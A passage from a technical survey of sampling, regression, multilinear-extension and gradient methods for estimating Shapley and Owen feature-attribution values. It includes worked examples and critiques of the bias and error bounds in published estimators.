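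The cause seems to be a mistake in the proof. In the formula above, all strata have equal weight, so a draw from a stratum with few draws counts for much more than a draw from one with many. The proof assumes that all draws count equally, which is true only under equal allocation. Austria's constituency has ten members, which makes 240 strata. One of them contains the coalitions with 20 of the other 23 constituencies and no other member of Austria's own. Proportional allocation takes 5 draws out of 10 million from this stratum, while equal allocation would take about 41,667. At a quota of 85%, Austria can be decisive only when the coalition already has most of the votes, so its Owen value depends on strata like this one, which proportional allocation rarely samples.

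Equal allocation should therefore be the default for Owen values. Hoeffding's bound holds for it, and if every stratum gets the same whole number of draws, the variance is never larger than under simple random sampling. Proportional allocation suits the Banzhaf–Owen value, which weights each stratum in proportion to its size.

Saavedra-Nieves also derives a limit on the estimate's error by adding up the possible errors of the strata. For Austria, this limit is about 0.28 at the 95% level, which is too large to be useful because the values of all 179 countries sum to 1.

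A second test divided milk quotas among 82 councils in the Spanish province of A Coruña, grouped by county. The errors shrank as the number of draws rose from 100,000 to 10 million. A third test divided the cost of a runway among 1,258 plane movements, grouped by airline. Even with 100 million draws, many estimates were far from the exact values. The simple random sampling method from 2018 had done better on the same game.

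Saavedra-Nieves suggests that the many interchangeable planes and the large strata may be responsible. Interchangeable players alone shouldn't cause trouble, as the nine sensors show. But a plane adds to the cost only if no plane already present needs as expensive a runway, which happens mostly in small coalitions. If this test also used proportional allocation, it would have had the same problem as the voting game.

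Stratified estimates don't automatically satisfy efficiency. The article corrects this by multiplying each estimate by $v(N)$ and dividing by the sum of the estimates, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. This works for costs and votes, where the values have the same sign, but it is risky for attributions, which can have opposite signs. If the exact values are $12$ and $-12$, then $v(N) = 0$, and the correction turns both estimates into zero, or divides by zero if they sum to zero.

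### Sampling background records along with coalitions

These methods take $v(S)$ as given. Computing it with a fixed baseline takes one model run. The marginal expectation is an average over background records, so with 1,000 records each marginal contribution, which is the difference between two values of $v$, takes 2,000 runs.

*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, whose first author is Kostas Kotsiopoulos, avoids this by drawing a record at the same time as a coalition. Each sample consists of a set of groups $R$, a set $S$ within the feature's own group, and one record $z$ that supplies all the missing values. With $C = Q(R) \cup S$, the sampled difference is

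$$\Delta = f\big(x_{C \cup \{i\}},\, z_{N \setminus (C \cup \{i\})}\big) - f\big(x_C,\, z_{N \setminus C}\big)$$

For a given coalition, the average of $\Delta$ over all records is the marginal contribution under the marginal expectation. Averaging over coalitions then gives the marginal Owen value, so the estimate is still unbiased. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already sampled coalitions and records together for Shapley values, but did not prove how fast the error falls. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove this for a wide class of values, including the Owen and Banzhaf–Owen values.

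Suppose that half of 1,000 background records are $(0,0,0)$ and half are $(1,1,1)$. In the small network, feature 1 now has a marginal Owen value of 1.5. Averaging over all the records for every coalition gives samples with a variance of 6.75, and each sample takes 2,000 runs of the network. Drawing one record per coalition raises the variance to 15.75 but takes only two runs per sample. Reaching the same accuracy then requires 2.3 times as many samples but about 430 times fewer runs in total.

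Using $K$ coalitions with $K$ records for each takes on the order of $K^2$ runs per feature, while drawing $K$ pairs of one coalition and one record takes $2K$. Both methods estimate the Owen value for the population the records come from, with a root-mean-square error of order $K^{-1/2}$. If each record supplies one sample, the number of samples can't exceed the number of records. Drawing records repeatedly from the same dataset allows more samples, but the estimate then converges to the exact value for that dataset, which is only an estimate of the population value.

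### A variance bound that grows too fast

The error shrinks at the rate $K^{-1/2}$, but its size also depends on the constant in front. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues bound the variance of one sample by four times the product of the largest weight in Owen's formula, which is $1/(mg)$, and a sum of the model's mean squared outputs over $2^{m-1+g}$ coalitions.

For ten groups of ten and a network with outputs between 0 and 12, each mean square can be as large as 144. The bound can then reach

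$$4 \cdot \frac{2^{19}}{100} \cdot 144 \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

Read literally, this would require an enormous sample, and the number would keep growing exponentially with the number of groups and their size.

The growth comes from the proof, which gives every coalition the largest weight, not from the sampling. If the outputs lie between 0 and 12, no single difference can exceed 12 in absolute value, so its variance can't exceed 144. More generally, if a model's outputs lie in an interval of length $L$, the root-mean-square error is at most $L/\sqrt{K}$, however many features and groups there are. The published bound also covers unbounded models, as long as the mean squared outputs are finite.

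### The accelerated version and the experiments

The basic algorithm draws separate coalitions for every feature. The accelerated version draws coalitions in advance and shares them among all the features in a group. It draws $R$ from all the groups, including the feature's own, and $S$ from all the members of the group, including the feature itself. A sample counts as zero for feature $i$ if $i$ is already present. The other samples are multiplied by

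$$\frac{m}{m - |R|} \cdot \frac{g}{g - |S|}$$

which makes up for the lost samples and keeps the estimate unbiased. The model can then process the whole table of inputs in a few large batches.

For 100 features in ten groups of ten, sharing coalitions only reduces the number of model runs per round from 200 to 110. The multiplication also adds noise. In the small network with a fixed baseline, feature 1 contributes 24 with probability 1/8 instead of 12 with probability 1/4. The mean is still 3, but the variance rises from 27 to 63. With ten groups of ten, the average squared sample becomes about 8.6 times as large if contributions are unrelated to coalition size.

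Adding features one by one in a complete order looks better on both counts. An analyst can draw one record and replace its values one at a time with those of the input being explained, keeping the features of each group together in the order. This takes 101 model runs for 100 features and needs no multiplication. The model can also process the runs in batches.

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues tested their Owen estimator on synthetic data with a logistic function as the model. The first test had six features, divided into three groups of mutually dependent features. They computed the exact Owen values of one feature for a background set of 100 records, and compared them with estimates from $K = 512$ to $K = 16{,}384$ samples. They repeated each estimate 50 times, and the mean squared error fell in proportion to $1/K$, as expected from the theory.

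The second test increased the number of features from 6 to 18 and put 14 of them in one group. The absolute error hardly changed. The relative error rose slightly because more features shared a limited output, so each received less. These results support the direct argument about bounded models and show how loose the published variance bound is. They don't show how the method compares with others on real networks, since the tests included no other methods and no real networks.

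Game theorists approximated values for grouped features in 2018, though their work didn't deal with background data. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, writing later, believed that nobody had approximated such values before.

### Regression estimators for Shapley values

In the sampling methods so far, most runs help to estimate the values of only one or two features. Regression can use every run for all the features at once. It fits an additive game, in which each feature has a fixed worth, to the observed values of $v$:

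$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\varnothing \ne S \subsetneq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With these weights the solution is exactly the Shapley value, a fact that Covert and Lee explain in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020). In the small network, all six coalitions in the sum have weight 1/3. By symmetry, set $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = t$ and $\phi_3 = 12 - 2t$. The weighted squared error is then $4t^2 - 16t + 48$, which is smallest at $t = 2$ and gives $(2,2,8)$.

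KernelSHAP, the method behind SHAP's Kernel explainer, solves this regression using a random sample of coalitions. It first draws a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then a random coalition of that size (*Faithful Group Shapley Value*, 2025). According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), the estimates converge to the Shapley values and their bias approaches zero as the sample grows. Neither property bounds the error for a given sample size.

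*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) provides such a limit for a variant called Leverage SHAP. A leverage score measures how much one row of data can influence a regression. Computing these scores for $2^n$ coalitions would normally be infeasible, but here they have a simple formula. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that, in practice, the method draws every coalition size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability. The regression is nearly optimal with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than $n$.

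What this means for the attributions depends on how well an additive game fits. Let $E$ be the weighted squared error of the exact Shapley values $\phi$. Suppose that the estimate $\hat\phi$ also satisfies efficiency and has an error of at most $(1+\varepsilon)E$. Because the weighted regression treats all directions equally once the total is fixed, it follows that

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon \cdot \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot E$$

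For the small network, $E = 32$, so the squared distance is at most $48\varepsilon$. If the game is additive, $E = 0$ and the estimate is exact. Strong interactions make $E$ larger, which weakens the guarantee.

Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, fit a more flexible surrogate that allows interactions among up to $k$ features. They prove that for $k = 1$, 2 or 3 it gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes every coalition. They give no guarantee for a sample of coalitions and say they know of none for any least-squares method, but Leverage SHAP has one.

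In tests on games with 9 to 14 players, the surrogate with $k = 3$ converged faster than KernelSHAP on four of the six datasets shown, and KernelSHAP initially did better on the other two. The surrogate's flexibility requires many parameters. With $k = 3$ and 100 features, it has 166,750, and fitting it without further assumptions takes at least that many evaluations.

### Could regression estimate Owen values?

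The regression has been extended, but apparently no published version estimates individual Owen values. *FW-Shapley* (2025) adapts the regression to weighted Shapley values, which use different weights for different coalition sizes. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) uses whole groups as the players, which gives the sum of the Owen values in each group but doesn't divide it among the members.

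Applying Owen's formula to the fitted surrogate of Pelegrina and colleagues doesn't generally give the correct Owen values. Owen and Shapley values are equal when features interact only in pairs or not at all, so a surrogate with $k = 1$ or 2 gives Shapley values instead. In the small network, the estimates would converge to the Shapley values $(2,2,8)$ as more coalitions were sampled. A surrogate with $k = 3$ can represent this three-feature game exactly and would give the Owen values $(3,3,6)$, but the theorem about Shapley values doesn't guarantee correct Owen values in larger games.

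The two-step form of the Owen value suggests a better way. A first regression over whole groups estimates each group's total. Within group $B_k$, the Owen values are the Shapley values of the game $w_k$ defined earlier, so a second regression can fit them with the same kind of weights:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subsetneq B_k} \mu_k(T)\Big(w_k(T) - \sum_{i \in T} \psi_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B_k} \psi_i = w_k(B_k)$$

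where $\mu_k$ is the weight $\mu$ with the group's size in place of $n$. For the two sensors, $w(\{1\}) = w(\{2\}) = w(\{1,2\}) = 6$, and the regression returns 3 for each.

Each $w_k(T)$ is hard to compute exactly because it is itself an average over $2^{m-1}$ sets of other groups. Drawing one set $R$ at random and using $v(Q(R) \cup T) - v(Q(R))$ gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. Leverage SHAP's guarantee assumes exact values of the game, so extending it to these estimates would require a new proof that accounts for the noise.

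## Estimates from derivatives of the multilinear extension

The methods in the previous section sample coalitions or orders directly. Another family of estimators is based on Owen's 1972 multilinear extension, which turns a game into a smooth function of probabilities. Shapley values are integrals of this function's derivatives, and a small change to the method gives Owen values.

### From coalitions to probabilities

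The multilinear extension is the expected value of the game when each feature $i$ is present independently with probability $p_i$:

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big(\prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)\Big)\, v(S)$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can occur, and $F$ equals that coalition's worth. The function is linear in each variable separately, and Owen showed that it is the only such function that agrees with $v$ on every coalition.

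In the small network with the baseline at zero, the output is 12 when feature 3 is present along with at least one of features 1 and 2. At least one of those two is present with probability $p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$, so

$$F = 12\,p_3\,(p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2)$$

Multiplying this out gives $12p_1p_3 + 12p_2p_3 - 12p_1p_2p_3$. The coefficients are those of the unanimity games from earlier sections, because all members of $T$ are present with probability $\prod_{i \in T} p_i$.

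### Owen's integral for the Shapley value

Because $F$ is linear in $p_i$, its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is the value of $F$ at $p_i = 1$ minus its value at $p_i = 0$. This is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a random coalition of the others. Owen's result is that the Shapley value is the average of this derivative along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

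$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

To see why, let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, so the expected marginal contribution of $i$ is its Shapley value. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, independently of the rest. The expected contribution of $i$ is then the derivative at $(t, \dots, t)$, and the integral averages this derivative over the arrival time.

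The algebra gives the same result. At time $t$, feature $i$ finds exactly the coalition $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}$, and

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight in the Shapley formula.

For feature 1 in the small network, the derivative is $12p_3(1-p_2)$, or $12t(1-t)$ on the diagonal, and its integral is $12\,(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13) = 2$. For feature 3, the derivative on the diagonal is $12(2t - t^2)$, which integrates to 8. Evaluating the derivatives only at $t = \tfrac12$ would give the Banzhaf values $(3, 3, 9)$, which add up to 15 instead of 12.

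### Two probabilities for the Owen value

The Owen value needs separate arrival times for groups and for members. Let each group arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, and give each feature a second random time that decides its place within its group. Suppose that the group of feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, and that $i$ has the time $s$ within it. Every other group is then completely present with probability $t$ and completely missing otherwise, and every other member of $i$'s own group is present with probability $s$. Averaging over both times gives

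$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{t,s}\big[v(Q(R) \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q(R) \cup S)\big]\,ds\,dt$$

where the random set $R$ contains each other group with probability $t$, and $S$ contains each other member of $i$'s group with probability $s$. Integrating over $t$ produces the Shapley weight for the groups in Owen's double sum, and integrating over $s$ produces the weight for the members.

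With the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, feature 1 adds 12 if feature 3 is present and feature 2 is missing. Its integrand is therefore $12t(1-s)$, and its value is the double integral, $12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 3$. Feature 3 adds 12 whenever features 1 and 2 are present, so its integrand is $12t$ and its value is 6.

For grouped players, Owen and Winter replace the variables of all features in an outside group with one variable $y$, then replace any higher power of $y$ with $y$. For feature 3, this turns $12p_3(p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2)$ into $12p_3(2y - y^2)$ and then into $12p_3y$. The last step is needed because the two sensors now arrive together, so both are present with probability $y$, not $y^2$. Without this step, feature 3 would get its Shapley value of 8.

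Giménez and Puente replace the integration with a multiplication in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*. If a term of the resulting polynomial involves $a$ features from $i$'s group, including $i$, and $b$ outside groups, its derivative on the diagonal is its coefficient times $s^{a-1}t^b$. Integrating over $s$ and $t$ divides the coefficient by $a(b+1)$, as in the formula that splits each $c_T$ first among groups and then among members.

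*The Owen and the Owen–Banzhaf Values* applies the procedure to the Madrid Assembly of 2015–2019, where four parties had 48, 37, 27 and 17 seats and a majority required 65. Without alliances, the Shapley values are $1/2$ for the largest party and $1/6$ for each of the others. If the largest and smallest parties form a group, the integrand for the smallest party is $s + t^2 - 2st$, so that party receives $1/3$. The largest receives $2/3$ and the other two nothing. The smallest party would also have received $1/3$ by forming a group with the other two parties instead.

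### Derivatives of the game, not of the network

Setting $p_1 = \tfrac12$ means that feature 1 is present in half of the coalitions. In each coalition the network receives either the feature's full value or its baseline, never a value in between. At $p = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the multilinear extension is 4.5, the average of eight outputs, whereas the network's output at the input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is 0. Integrated Gradients, which the next section covers, uses derivatives of the network itself along a straight line, rather than derivatives of the multilinear extension, and the two methods generally give different attributions.

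The integrals also don't reduce the number of coalitions, because each derivative is still an average over all the coalitions that feature $i$ can join. The calculation is easy if one can write the polynomial out in full, as for a parliament with four parties. For a network with many inputs, one has to choose some values of $t$ and sample coalitions at each.

This creates two errors. Sampling error comes from using a few coalitions at each $t$, and drawing more coalitions reduces it. Grid error comes from replacing the integral with a sum over a few values of $t$, and drawing more coalitions at those same values can't reduce it.

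### How far a grid can be off

The obvious approach is to take equally spaced values of $t$ from 0 to 1 and average the results. With $Q$ points, the expected estimate for feature 1 of the small network is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{k=0}^{Q-1} 12\,t_k(1-t_k) = 2\,\frac{Q-2}{Q-1}, \qquad t_k = \frac{k}{Q-1}$$

With 11 points, this is 1.8 instead of 2, no matter how many coalitions one draws. The full vector is $(1.8, 1.8, 7.8)$, which sums to 11.4, so the estimates also violate efficiency.

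Most of the error comes from the two ends. The points $t=0$ and $t=1$ each represent only half as much of the interval as the other points, but the plain average gives them full weight. The trapezoidal rule, which halves their weight, gives 1.98 with the same 11 points. Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through the points, needs only three:

$$\frac{1}{6}\Big(0 + 4 \cdot 12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0\Big) = 2$$

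It is exact here because Simpson's rule integrates every polynomial up to degree three without error.

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$ for every game. A term $c_T \prod_{j \in T} p_j$ contributes $c_T t^{|T|-1}$ to the derivative for each member of $T$, so the degree is at most $n-1$. The plain average has no grid error for single features and pairs, because their terms are constant or linear in $t$. Grid error first appears with interactions among three features.

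Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses this fact to remove the grid error. With $k$ points, it integrates every polynomial of degree up to $2k-1$ exactly. The points are the zeros of a polynomial $L$ of degree $k$ whose product with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero. Dividing the integrand by $L$ lets us write it as $qL + r$, where $q$ and $r$ both have degree below $k$. The term $qL$ integrates to zero and is also zero at every grid point, so it adds nothing to the integral or to the estimate. The $k$ points, with the right weights, integrate the remainder $r$ exactly.

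Therefore, $n/2$ points, rounded up, are enough for $n$ features. The small network needs two, at about 0.211 and 0.789, and the integrand $12t(1-t)$ is exactly 2 at both. A hundred features need 50 points, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit need 392. If no interaction involves more than ten features, five points are enough for any number of features, but an analyst rarely knows in advance whether this is true.

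With these points and weights, the sampled estimate is unbiased but still has sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the estimate if one multiplies each draw by its weight.

### Owen sampling

Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, turned Owen's integral into an estimator they call Owen sampling. At each of a set of equally spaced values of $t$, it draws $M$ random coalitions and records every feature's marginal contribution. It then averages each feature's contributions over all the draws. Okhrati and Lipani set $M = 2$ throughout and increased accuracy by using more values of $t$.

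A variant, halved Owen sampling, pairs each random coalition with its complement, which can reduce the variance of the estimate. In the small network, feature 1 adds 12 to the coalition $\{3\}$ and nothing to its complement $\{2\}$, so the two members of a pair never both give 12. At $t = \tfrac12$, the average of a pair has variance 9, while the average of two independent draws has variance 13.5.

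Okhrati and Lipani tested both methods on a network that predicts credit card defaults from 15 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. They compared the two methods with the random-order sampling of Castro, Gómez and Tejada, using 2,000 samples per method and 50 test records.

| Method | Mean squared error | Time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | $0.56 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.0 ms |
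| Owen sampling | $0.32 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.0 ms |
| Halved Owen sampling | $0.12 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.0 ms |

The network outputs probabilities, so even estimates from random orders had a typical error below 0.001. Exact values weren't available for MNIST digits, so Okhrati and Lipani compared how much the estimates fluctuated. Estimates from their methods fluctuated less, but this comparison can't detect a bias that all the estimates share.

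They prove that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of grid points and $M$ both increase, but they give no error bound for a finite sample. Increasing the number of grid points alone is enough, because it reduces the grid error and also adds independent draws, which reduces the sampling error. Increasing only $M$ leaves the grid error unchanged, as the estimate of 1.8 shows.

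### The bias and how to remove it

Chen, Covert and colleagues reported without proof in 2022 that Owen sampling is biased. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, prove the bias with a game in which any two of three players produce 1 unit. Each player's Shapley value is $1/3$. With grid points at 0, ½ and 1, a player's expected contributions are 0, ½ and 0 respectively, so the estimate averages $1/6$.

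Their proof covers only this three-point grid, but they expect the bias to persist on any finite grid. In the small network, it does persist for equally spaced points, since $2(Q-2)/(Q-1)$ is below 2 for every $Q$.

The bias matters most when software keeps the grid fixed. The library shapiq takes a plain average over ten points by default, and a larger budget only adds coalitions at the same ten points. For feature 1 of the small network, its estimates would converge to about 1.78. The code includes a comment warning that using fewer points increases the bias.

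The simplest fix is to draw $t$ at random for every coalition, as Chen and colleagues had suggested. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing datasets, calls this version Owen-Shapley and compares its own method with it. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that the random version is unbiased. They also prove that it is equivalent to drawing coalitions directly, because drawing a random $t$ and then a coalition selects each coalition with probability equal to its Shapley weight.

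They then reduce the variance in two ways. The first is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and draw one random $t$ from each. The second is to draw equally many coalitions of every size, without using $t$. The table compares the methods for feature 1 of the small network, whose Shapley value is 2. Dividing the last column by the number of draws gives the variance of the estimate.

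| Method | Expected estimate | Variance × number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Owen sampling, 11 points | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Two Gauss–Legendre points | 2 | 20 |
| Random $t$, or coalitions drawn directly | 2 | 20 |
| One random $t$ from each of many narrow intervals | 2 | about 19.2 |
| Equal numbers of each coalition size | 2 | 12 |

Owen sampling with 11 fixed points is biased, but it has a smaller mean squared error than sampling $t$ at random up to about 70 draws. Beyond that, the bias outweighs the benefit of lower variance. If the grid grows with the budget, as in Okhrati and Lipani's experiments, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance and soon becomes negligible.

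Pollmann and Staudacher's experiments fit this pattern. They used an airport cost game with 100 players, a voting game with 50, and models trained on three small datasets. One of the models was a neural network that predicts Californian house prices from eight features. In all five tests, random $t$ did worst, Owen sampling and the version with intervals did about equally well, and equal numbers of each size did best. The paper shows the errors only in plots.

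They also prove that drawing equal numbers of each size never has a higher variance than the version with intervals, provided that every feature gets nearly equal numbers of contributions at each size. This condition can fail when there are many features, because their program shares coalitions among all features and a feature may get no contributions at some sizes. In the airport game, the method worked reliably only from about 70,000 evaluations. For 784 pixels, drawing even one coalition of each size would take 616,225 evaluations.

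Pollmann and Staudacher conclude that the multilinear extension offers no advantage for sampling a model whose internal structure is unknown. The proofs support this for random $t$ and for intervals. Pollmann and Staudacher didn't test better integration rules, but removing the grid error in the table above still left a variance of 20, compared with 12 for sampling by size.

### A method based on leverage scores

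*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) keeps the grid but uses Simpson's rule, with 11 points for up to 20 features and 21 points for more. The two end points need no sampling because each involves only one coalition. At the other points, ordinary sampling mostly draws coalitions whose size is close to $t(n-1)$. The new method draws very small and very large coalitions more often and corrects for this with weights, an approach related to the leverage scores in Leverage SHAP. The planned total is $5n$ coalitions, or $2^{n-1}$ if that is fewer.

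Simpson's rule reduces the grid error but does not remove it. Suppose a model has 121 features and outputs 12 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each Shapley value is about 0.10, but Simpson's rule with 21 points gives 0.20, even with exact derivatives.

The weights cause a further error. When a size has at most 100 coalitions, the method lists them all but still uses the weights intended for sampled coalitions. A size with $c$ coalitions then counts in proportion to $c^2$, whatever $t$ is. In the small network the method lists every coalition, so there is no sampling error, and Simpson's rule would be exact. Yet the printed formulas give $(3.73, 3.73, 9.73)$ instead of $(2, 2, 8)$.

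Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are "approximate rather than unbiased" and say they care only about the ranking of the features. All three errors in this example are equal, so the ranking is still correct. With four or more features, the errors can differ and the ranking can change. The program may also differ from the printed formulas.

Their experiments measure the importance of features across a dataset, not attributions for one prediction. The value $v(S)$ is the accuracy score of a model retrained on only the features in $S$. To test each ranking, they removed features in order of estimated importance, retrained the model each time, and scored the ranking higher if accuracy fell sooner. They used LightGBM, which combines decision trees, and TabM, a neural network for tabular data.

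| Dataset and model | Score, exact Shapley | Score, new method | Time, exact | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material strength (15 features), LightGBM | 0.5320 | 0.5319 | 11.6 min | 15 s |
| Material strength, TabM | 0.4912 | 0.4925 | 197 min | 4.3 min |
| Income (11 features), LightGBM | 0.0700 | 0.0732 | 2.9 min | 58 s |
| Income, TabM | 0.0543 | 0.0543 | 19.1 min | 4.8 min |
| Crime (121 features), LightGBM | infeasible | 0.2014 | infeasible | 5.1 min |
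| Crime, TabM | infeasible | 0.2409 | infeasible | 28.5 min |

The method is fast, and its rankings are useful for choosing features. On the crime data, it scored best of all the tested methods with TabM and second best with LightGBM. But it sometimes scores higher than the exact Shapley values it estimates, so the score can't measure how close the estimates are to those values. Liu and colleagues don't report the estimates' numerical errors or prove an error bound.

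Their tables also have a column called "Exact Owen", which contains Shapley values computed through the 1972 integral. Its rankings and scores are therefore identical to those for "Exact Shapley".

### Using the double integral for Owen values

All these methods, from Owen sampling to the leverage-based method, estimate only Shapley values. Apparently nobody has published a sampling method based on the double integral for the Owen value, although one is easy to construct. For each draw, it would include each of the other groups with probability $t$ and each of the other members of the feature's own group with probability $s$, then record the feature's marginal contribution.

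Here too, drawing both probabilities at random produces the same coalitions, with the same probabilities, as the basic method of the previous section, which shuffles the groups and then the members.

A grid over both $t$ and $s$ would be a different estimator, and its accuracy would depend on the points used. With nine interchangeable sensors in one group and feature 3 in another, the integrand for a sensor is $12t(1-s)^8$ and its Owen value is 0.67. A plain average over 11 values of each probability gives 0.91, while Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral with one value of $t$ and five of $s$. With $m$ groups and $g$ features in the group of $i$, the integrand has degree at most $m-1$ in $t$ and $g-1$ in $s$, so ten groups of ten features need a grid of only 25 points for an exact result.

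Such an estimator would be unbiased for any partition. But if the number of draws at each grid point is proportional to the point's weight, the estimator's variance can't be lower than that of stratified sampling with equal allocation.

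## Estimates from the gradients of the network itself

The derivatives in the previous section are derivatives of the game, and each one is an average over exponentially many coalitions. A neural network also has derivatives with respect to its inputs. Backpropagation computes all $n$ of them with one forward and one backward pass, which together take only a few times as long as a single run of the network. Attribution methods based on these gradients are fast even for images with thousands of pixels, but they generally do not compute the Shapley or Owen value.

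### Gradient times input

Let $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. The simplest method multiplies this change by the slope of the network at the input:

$$G_i = d_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

With a baseline of zero, this is the gradient times the input, which gives the method its name. It takes one forward and one backward pass and is exact for linear models.

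An estimate based on the slope at the input can fail badly when the slope changes between the baseline and the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the slope at the input is zero and the feature gets no credit.

The method can also give too much credit. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount, the foreign price per unit and the exchange rate. These change from $(4, 1, 1)$ to $(5, 12, 1.5)$, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end and adding the results gives 130.5, but the actual rise is 86. The Owen values in the table below are computed with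 price and exchange rate in one group, because together they determine the price in local currency.

| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final slope times change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Shapley value | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
| Owen value | 9.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 | 86 |

### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

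$$\mathrm{IG}_i = d_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The sum $\sum_i d_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes along the line. Its integral is therefore $f(x) - f(x')$, so the attributions satisfy efficiency.

Economists already knew the formula for Integrated Gradients as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, published in 1974. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two are identical when the cost function is the model. Sun and Sundararajan relate the rule to the Shapley value by splitting each feature's change into steps, shuffling the steps of all the features together, and averaging what each feature's steps contribute over many shuffles. With one step per feature, this average is the Shapley value. As the steps become smaller, the random paths stay closer to the straight line, and for well-behaved functions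 the averages approach Integrated Gradients.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{d_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The number of gradients needed doesn't depend directly on the number of features, whereas a single random order of the features of a 100-by-100 image takes about 10,000 runs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and computing more gradients if they don't. This check can detect a poor approximation, but it can also miss one because errors in different features can cancel. A correct sum also doesn't make the attributions Shapley values.

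Integrated Gradients has helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Apollo Research has applied the method inside networks to measure how strongly internal features interact, and to use those measurements to find modules.

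Expected Gradients, from Gabriel Erion and colleagues, averages over baselines as well:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is a random record from the data and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Each sample takes one gradient, and the sampling error shrinks with more samples, as it does for other averages. Expected Gradients relates to the marginal expectation as Integrated Gradients relates to a fixed baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) found that both methods converged after about 128 gradients on its image networks.

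### When Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value

Sun and Sundararajan prove that Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree for every baseline and input exactly when the function is the sum of an additive function, in which each term involves a single feature, and a multilinear function, in which no feature is raised to a power above one. The firm's spending is multilinear, so the second row of the table also gives its Integrated Gradients.

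A squared feature in a product is enough to break the agreement. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\,x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Integrated Gradients gives

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac23 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

Splitting each feature's change into two half-steps gives $(\tfrac{7}{12}, \tfrac{5}{12})$, which lies between the two results.

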